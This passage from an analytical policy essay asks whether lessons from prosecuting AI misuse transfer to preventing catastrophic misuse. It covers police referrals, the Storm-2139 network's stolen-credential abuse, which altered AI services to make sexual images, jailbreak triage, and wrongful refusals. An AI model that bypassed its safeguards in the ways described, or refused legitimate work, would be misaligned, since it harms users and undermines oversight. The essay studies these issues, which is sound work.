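In the United States, prosecutions over intimate deepfakes have produced clearer outcomes. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish a fake sexual image of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher means to cause harm or does cause it. The first person convicted under the act seems to have been James Strahler of Ohio. *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio, reports that he pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had harassed at least six women and sent fake pornographic videos of one of them to her co-workers. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a judge later sentenced him to 15 years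 in prison.

The following month, prosecutors in New York charged two more men. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, alleges that one posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and the other about 113 albums depicting about 50. Each faces up to two years in prison if convicted. These numbers are small beside the hundreds of thousands of fake images on one website that US authorities seized that June. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) cites experts who warn that such cases are getting harder to prosecute.

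### Evidence and legal precedent

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. Investigators in such a case may have to work out which service produced which image, ask the company for its records before it deletes them, and show that the phone's owner wrote the prompts. They would need the same skills if the owner were planning to attack a water system. Investigating a voice-cloning fraud would give them practice in tracing payments, which might later help them find a plotter's reseller or laboratory supplier. Each time they seize a computer that runs a downloaded model, they could learn where such programs store their records and how suspects try to delete them.

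But Strahler's case began when someone reported him to a local police department and a county sheriff, who passed the case to the FBI. A biological plot may have no victims to report it until after the attack. Fraud and harassment cases therefore teach police to reconstruct a crime after a complaint, but do much less to teach them to notice one being prepared.

Some of the skills are also too specialised to transfer. Riehle describes how hard it is to identify real victims in cases of AI-generated child abuse images. An investigator who gets good at telling real children from generated ones would still need a biologist to judge whether a hundred answers about purifying proteins add up to instructions for making a weapon.

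New laws on deepfakes will probably help even less. Publishing a fake nude image was not clearly a crime in many places before these laws, but murder, terrorism and making biological weapons were already serious crimes. Even Strahler's 15 years are probably mostly for his other offences, since the two men charged in New York under the new act face no more than two years each. Precedents about AI companies would be more useful in a mass-harm case, particularly on which records they must keep and when they must warn somebody.

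### When a company tells the police

OpenAI's rules for warning the police about violence have several stages, which OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes:

1. Classifiers and other automated tools flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context and decides whether the user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
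4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Most cases go no further than a ban. One that reached the police involved a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT in detail how he meant to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. According to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, which relays a report from the German newspaper Bild, OpenAI's systems flagged his messages, an employee read them, and the company told the FBI, which alerted investigators in Palm Beach, Florida. A court gave the man eight years' probation, banned him from owning firearms and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years.

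The procedure had a different result in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Staff reviewed the account, banned it and considered telling the police, but the company decided not to because it saw no "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). In February 2026, the teenager, by then 18, killed her mother and a sibling at home, then an educator and five students at a school, and then herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

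An earlier warning might not have prevented the killings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home but later returned them. A referral would have given them another reason for concern. It is unclear whether they would have acted on it, although a psychologist who studies youth violence told the newspaper that OpenAI had missed an opportunity.

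OpenAI also missed a second ChatGPT account that the attacker used after the ban. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canadian ministers. The company had a system for catching banned users who came back, but found this account only after the attacker's name became public. Linking accounts is one of the skills fraud investigators practise most, so lessons from minor misuse ought to have helped here. O'Leary doesn't explain in the letter why the system failed.

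### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company tells the police. It says it would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. But according to O'Leary's letter, work on the new criteria had begun several months earlier, so the attack can't have been the only reason for the change. After meeting the ministers, OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

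The letter doesn't mention reviewing old bans. When a company loosens its criteria, some of the people it banned under the stricter ones may meet the new standard. The company already has their cases on file, so it could apply what it has learned to them with little effort.

Canadian law had changed less by late September 2026. Parliament was considering Bill C-34, which would require AI companies to reduce the risk of chatbots producing harmful content and to have protocols for conversations about suicide or violence (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general also wanted changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor, thought those changes unnecessary because existing offences and the bill would together give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

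The courts may set a precedent sooner. On September 21, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company should have alerted the police (Bruno, 2026, *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*). If the province wins, other AI companies will have a strong reason to report more users, including people who might be planning something much worse than a shooting. The companies would also report more harmless people. Bruno warns that requiring companies to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, and OpenAI points out that an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

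Suppose a company refers 200 users to the police every three months, and 20 of them would otherwise attack somebody. If it loosens its criteria and refers 5,000, including 30 who would attack, police have to look into 4,800 more people to find ten more attackers, or 480 for each one. The extra work may be too much if each attacker would injure one person, but worthwhile if one of the ten would kill thousands. A company should therefore accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is larger.

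The present criteria depend more on how soon the harm might come. This suits a shooting, which a person may carry out within days of deciding to. A biological plot could take months, and for most of that time the harm would not be imminent. OpenAI no longer expects users to state their plans in full, but someone who asks technical questions about a virus without mentioning hurting anyone would probably still not meet its standard. Companies would need a separate rule for such cases, perhaps one that sends them to biologists before the police.

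OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline, so the figure can't show whether the new criteria led to more referrals. It would be more useful to know how many of the people referred were new to the police, and in how many cases police found a real threat.

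All of these referrals concerned plans for credible and imminent attacks, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a summary of evidence to a British public inquiry. The summary gets the month of the Tumbler Ridge attack wrong, so it may be wrong about the referrals too. If it is right about them, OpenAI's staff get their practice at making referrals from threats of violence, not fraud. The lessons would then transfer from one kind of violence to another, which is a narrower claim than the learning view makes.

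### Police in other countries

Cooperation between countries is probably the most transferable thing these prosecutions build. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, describes an example in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police told US investigators about the seized website, CFAKE.com, which published fake pornography of famous women. The Americans gathered evidence and passed it to France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, and French police arrested someone in Nice in June 2026. The convention's provisions on electronic evidence apply to any crime, so officials could use the same route to send a bioterrorist's chat records abroad.

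Operation Cumberland involved police from 19 countries. Information from Europol, the EU's police agency, led a cybercrime unit in Bosnia and Herzegovina to a suspect in Banja Luka, according to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*. A small unit that has already acted on a tip from Europol is better prepared if the next tip concerns an attack on a power station, because its officers know whom to call and what a judge will ask for.

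The pace of these cases is less encouraging. Danish police arrested the main suspect in Operation Cumberland in November 2024, and the coordinated arrests came about three months later. Police investigating distributors can wait until they have identified the whole network, though children may suffer in the meantime. They might have only days to stop a plot to release a pathogen, and an ordinary prosecution gives them little practice at moving that fast.

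Some governments also do not cooperate with foreign investigations. Russia, China and Iran have not joined the Budapest Convention, and a government is unlikely to hand over hackers who work for it. Naming these hackers may embarrass the government, but police will rarely get to question them or examine their computers. Prosecutors therefore learn least from the best-resourced attackers that AI companies detect.

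### Whom prosecution deters

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) makes one of the stronger claims for deterrence. In December 2024, the company sued ten unidentified people over a network it calls Storm-2139. Members collected Microsoft customers' exposed credentials, used them to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and sold access with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website the network depended on. The company later named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

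The lawsuit alarmed the network. Members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email claimed that a single proxy, a relay for the stolen access, had more than 3,500 users. Others posted the lawyers' names and personal details online. Microsoft treats the reaction as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact", but people frightened by a lawsuit can still carry on, or leave the trade to someone else. Google later saw more buyers and more sellers of stolen AI accounts in 2026, though the trade might have grown faster without the lawsuit.

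A long sentence deters little if offenders don't expect to be caught. Suppose a publisher of deepfakes has a 1% chance of going to prison for two years. His expected punishment is about a week (0.01 × 730 days). A 15-year sentence would raise that to about 55 days, while a 10% chance of the two-year sentence would raise it to 73. Regular prosecutions can therefore deter more than an occasional long sentence, especially when people commit these crimes for money or amusement.

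Deterrence is most likely to help prevent a catastrophe by frightening the people who sell tools and access. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people may not care about prison at all, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker died by suicide. But such a person may depend on suppliers who do care. If police start arresting people who resell stolen access, a reseller with no interest in biology might stop selling to strangers, and a would-be bioterrorist would then lose a supplier.

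The people police catch are often careless in ways that a skilled attacker would avoid. Strahler left his victims threatening voicemails, and the man in the Florida case typed out his plans where OpenAI could read them. Convicting such people protects their victims but gives investigators little experience with people who conceal their purpose. Cases against organised resellers are better practice, because the resellers use aliases and borrowed accounts to hide and operate under several countries' laws.

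### Units and agreements that serve both

Some prosecutors already work on both ordinary and national security cases. The National Security and Cybercrime Section of the US attorney's office in Brooklyn is prosecuting the two men accused of publishing deepfakes. If its lawyers learn from that case how to present AI evidence to a jury, they can use that knowledge to prosecute a spy or a terrorist. The CFAKE seizure involved a homeland security field office, a cybercrime laboratory and the Justice Department's specialists in computer crime and international requests, all of whom could help investigate an attack on critical infrastructure.

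These units are less useful against a biological plot. Public health laboratories judge whether a culture is dangerous, export control officials judge whether a purchase makes sense for a medical laboratory, and the regulators of work with dangerous organisms judge whether a researcher needed a licence. None of them has a reason to take part in police work on romance scams.

Contacts between companies and the police can also be too specialised. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, announces support for police who investigate crimes against children. That support is worthwhile, but those officers would probably not be the right people to assess a virologist. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada are meant for any potential violence, so OpenAI could also use them to warn police about a biological weapon, but the officer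 who receives the warning would need to know which biologist to call.

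## Whether companies' incentives point safeguards at the visible or the severe

A company can learn the right lesson from a case of misuse and still not act on it, because the change would cost money and inconvenience customers. If companies mostly fix what the public can see, they may never use lessons from scams to guard against a catastrophe, even when those lessons would help.

### Why effort moves to what people can measure

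Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why rewarding results can backfire when a job has more than one part. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get higher scores but less teaching of what the test leaves out.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee divides his effort between two tasks, and his employer can measure the results of only one. On a fixed salary, he has no financial reason to prefer either task, so he divides his time as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, every hour on the other task costs him part of that bonus. If, apart from pay, he cares only about his total hours, he moves all of them to the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom can therefore explain why some jobs pay fixed wages even when good measures of output exist.

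When nobody can measure the second task, the best bonus rate for the first is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how fast each task gets more tiring as the employee does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much more tiring each task gets as the employee works on the other. The other terms in the lower line, the employee's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measure (σ₁²), only make the bonus smaller. If B₁ is 2, B₂ is 5 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the upper line is −0.5, and the employer would do better to penalise results on the measured task than to reward them.

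Work against scams, sexual deepfakes and offensive answers is easier to measure than work against catastrophic misuse. Victims complain, journalists publish screenshots, and a company can count the accounts it has banned, but not the catastrophes it has prevented. The two kinds of work also compete for the same people. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, for example, covers seven areas of harm, from scams to biological misuse. Managers who care about catastrophes can pay their staff a salary and tell them what to work on, but the managers answer to customers, investors and the press, who also reward what they can see.

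Another reason for companies to neglect rare mass harm is that outsiders would bear most of the cost. Suppose one more fraud investigator would prevent $2 million of losses a year, while one more biology investigator would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one in 10,000, an expected saving of $10 million a year. If the company bears 20% of the fraud losses, through lost customers and bad publicity, but only 1% of the catastrophe's cost, the fraud investigator saves it $400,000 and the biology investigator $100,000. Even if it measured both risks perfectly, it would hire the fraud investigator, although the biology investigator would do society five times as much good.

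### Scandals and wrongful refusals

Some safeguards have changed soon after a public outcry. In January 2026, xAI restricted how its chatbot Grok could edit pictures of real people, after users made sexualised images of women and regulators opened investigations. OpenAI also loosened its criteria for warning the police, but this is a weaker example because the company had begun work on the change before the Tumbler Ridge killings.

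Safeguards can also cause an outcry by being too strict. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with a hidden safeguard that limited help with developing advanced language models. Open-source researchers and some AI safety experts objected, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It kept the restriction and warned that the model might wrongly refuse more requests while the company refined its classifiers.

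Wrongful refusals are a steady commercial cost. If a provider receives 100 million requests a day and wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, 50,000 requests from honest users fail every day. Some of those users complain or switch to a competitor. But if the provider fails to stop an attacker, it may not find out for months, if ever. The provider therefore gets constant evidence that its safeguards are too strict and very little that they are too weak, even if they are both.

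Anthropic takes this cost into account when it fixes jailbreaks. Anthropic's risk report lists four things that determine how and how quickly it responds:

- whether the jailbreak is publicly known
- how well it works, and on how many kinds of question
- what resources each possible fix would need
- how the fix would affect legitimate users.

It makes sense to fix a public jailbreak quickly, because more people can use it. But this also gives priority to the attacks that would embarrass the company most. Anthropic does not disclose how much weight it gives each factor, so outsiders can't tell how often it has accepted a slower fix to spare its customers.

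Anthropic charges customers for some blocked requests to Fable 5 to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge applies when its classifiers for biology, distillation or frontier model development block a request before the model has answered. Requests that other classifiers block at that stage are free. Anthropic chose these three because they had the lowest rates of wrongful refusal as of September 2026. Distillation mainly harms Anthropic itself, so its inclusion fits the idea that companies refine the safeguards that protect their own interests, but the inclusion of biology fits that idea less well.

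Figures on staff and spending would be the best evidence, but no large AI company seems to publish them by type of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* comes closest. It mentions, when explaining the model's safeguards against hacking, that the company doubled the size of a group of researchers and engineers in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. This shows that a company can redirect people quickly towards a severe risk without waiting for an attack. If some of those staff had worked on fraud, the shift would be the opposite of what the incentive argument predicts.

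### Restrictions that came before a catastrophe

The strongest evidence against the incentive argument is that companies have restricted help with biology even when they knew this would make their models less useful to honest users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company expected many wrongful refusals and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

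An earlier decision is even harder to explain by public pressure. In the trial where people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, Claude Opus 4 raised their scores 2.53-fold. Anthropic had set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8-fold, but it applied them anyway because, after reviewing all its tests, it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. It also tightened its exemptions in November 2025. Each employee now has to show a need for an exemption, whereas a large organisation could previously get one covering everybody.

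Anthropic says it ranks threats by expected harm. It prioritizes defending against biological agents that could cause a pandemic, even though few people try to use them, because the damage could be so great. It ranks chemical weapons lower, partly because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause comparable damage, which would give defenders chances to detect the attacker. A company that ranked threats by number of incidents would put both far below fraud.

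But these restrictions may have lost Anthropic less business than they seem to. Blocking biology let it sell Fable 5 to everyone else, and biologists are probably a small share of its customers. Restricting hacking is a harder test of Anthropic's priorities, because programmers use the model heavily and hacking looks much like ordinary programming. Anthropic accepted some loss there too, since the redeployed model has a new classifier that flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Keeping that classifier strict while competitors relax theirs would be better evidence of its priorities than the biology block.

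The law now also pushes companies to address severe risks. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and New York has a similar law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to assess four risks from their most powerful models, and everyday fraud is not among them. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

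The penalties for breaching these duties differ greatly. California's is at most $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Both sets of duties face the multitask problem, because a regulator can check that a company has written a risk assessment more easily than it can check that the safeguards work.

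Voluntary commitments are weaker because companies can rewrite them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks. In February 2026, Semafor reported that a new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy also introduced risk reports, which the company expects to publish every three to six months, giving outsiders more information.

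The first of these reports concludes that Anthropic's work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", partly because it keeps the company in a position to do good. This may be true, but this reasoning makes Anthropic's commercial success a reason to accept risk, and Anthropic is poorly placed to judge that reason impartially.

### What rocket launches and near misses teach

Incentives matter less if organisations can't learn from small failures. Sitkin's "small losses" argument assumes they can, but the evidence is mixed.

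Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied orbital rocket launches, where failure is usually obvious. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. They found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. They estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, organisations would keep about 70% and 4% after three years.

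The same study found that organisations learned little from near misses or small failures, which counts against the learning view. In the summary's example, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch in 2002 but completed its mission, and NASA barely investigated. The next year, the same kind of accident led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

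The launch figures may partly reflect the statistical method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai's study among several that relate each outcome to running totals of successes and failures. Suppose an organisation has a constant 1% risk of failure per launch, and its hundredth launch is its first failure. That failure comes when its total of successes is at its highest and its total of past failures is still zero. The same pattern recurs before each later failure, so the method can make successes appear to raise the risk and failures appear to lower it, even though nobody has learned anything.

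To check this, the critics generated 1,000 random datasets that contained no learning, and the method produced statistically significant effects in most of them. They did not rerun the launch study, whose additional controls may reduce the problem. They also applied a different method to liver transplants, comparing each operation's outcome with those of the next few, and found no direct evidence of learning from failure. The finding that rocket organisations learned more from failure than from success is therefore doubtful, as are the 89% and 34% figures.

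Organizations can forget even the lessons of a disaster. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA hired more safety staff and gave them higher status. UT News' *On Challenger Anniversary, We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) attributes the later loss of Columbia to gradual forgetting, as managers became more concerned with deadlines and launch delays. The multitask result would predict much the same, because a late launch is easier to notice than a slight increase in danger.

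Experiments help explain why people learn so little from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one. Both ratings differed significantly from the rating of the manager who had failed. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

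This supports the worry that AI companies will find years without a catastrophe more reassuring than they should.

People who see near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimate the danger and take more risks, according to a study by Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, reports that NASA staff recognised more near misses when their leaders stressed safety over other goals and emphasised the project's importance.

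Airlines have done better. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley that used data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines learned from a near miss only when it belonged to a recognised category that people knew had caused accidents before. Other near misses were easy to misread. At Atlanta's airport, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in one month without colliding, which could be a sign of danger or of skilled controllers.

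A foiled scam meets both of the airlines' conditions, since fraud is a familiar category and has hurt many people. AI-aided biological misuse meets only the first, since Anthropic recognises it as a category but it has not yet caused a catastrophe. If AI companies learn the way airlines did, they will learn most readily from the kinds of misuse that have already done damage.

A ban is especially easy to mistake for a success. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account before the attack, and anyone who looked only at that ban at the time would have thought the system had worked.

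### Changing what companies are rewarded for

Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that employers should put hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that rewards for the easy-to-measure tasks don't draw effort away from the others. By that reasoning, an AI provider could fund a biology team whose resources managers can't divert during a wave of scams, and avoid judging the team by how many accounts it bans. But separating the teams could also stop lessons from spreading between them, which the learning view depends on. A company could keep the budgets separate while sharing tools for linking accounts and moving investigators between teams.

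Outside audits would make neglect of severe risks easier to see. Anthropic removed some details of its safeguards from its published risk report to protect public safety, but an auditor with confidential access could check them. The auditor should also see how many people work on preventing each kind of misuse, and how often the company delayed a fix to avoid wrongful refusals. An auditor chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, so it might be better for a regulator to assign one.

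Liability would make companies pay for more of the harm they now leave to others, but it works poorly for the largest disasters. Anthropic's report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion could pay only about 6% of that amount before it went bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it account for the other 94%.

To get around this limit, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller harms that carried a risk of a much larger one. Suppose a criminal used a weakness to cause $1 million of damage, and the same weakness had a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a $1 trillion catastrophe. The court could add $100 million for that risk. Companies would then have a strong reason to treat minor misuse as a warning, but only when it exposed a weakness that someone attempting a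 catastrophic attack could also use. Nobody could estimate that probability with much confidence, and a company facing such damages might try to hide the incident.

Reporting schemes for near misses therefore need to protect the people who report. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai advises leaders to analyse small failures and near misses instead of waiting for major ones, and not to stigmatise those involved. NASA has run a confidential scheme for American aviation since the 1970s, so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can penalise them. No law requires an equivalent for AI companies, and a biological plot that safeguards stopped would probably not count as a critical safety incident under California law.

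The questions on the form would matter too, because asking staff "Did the safeguards stop the user?" encourages them to record a success. It would be better to ask what the user could have done with a second account or a more permissive model, and which other safeguard would have stopped him.
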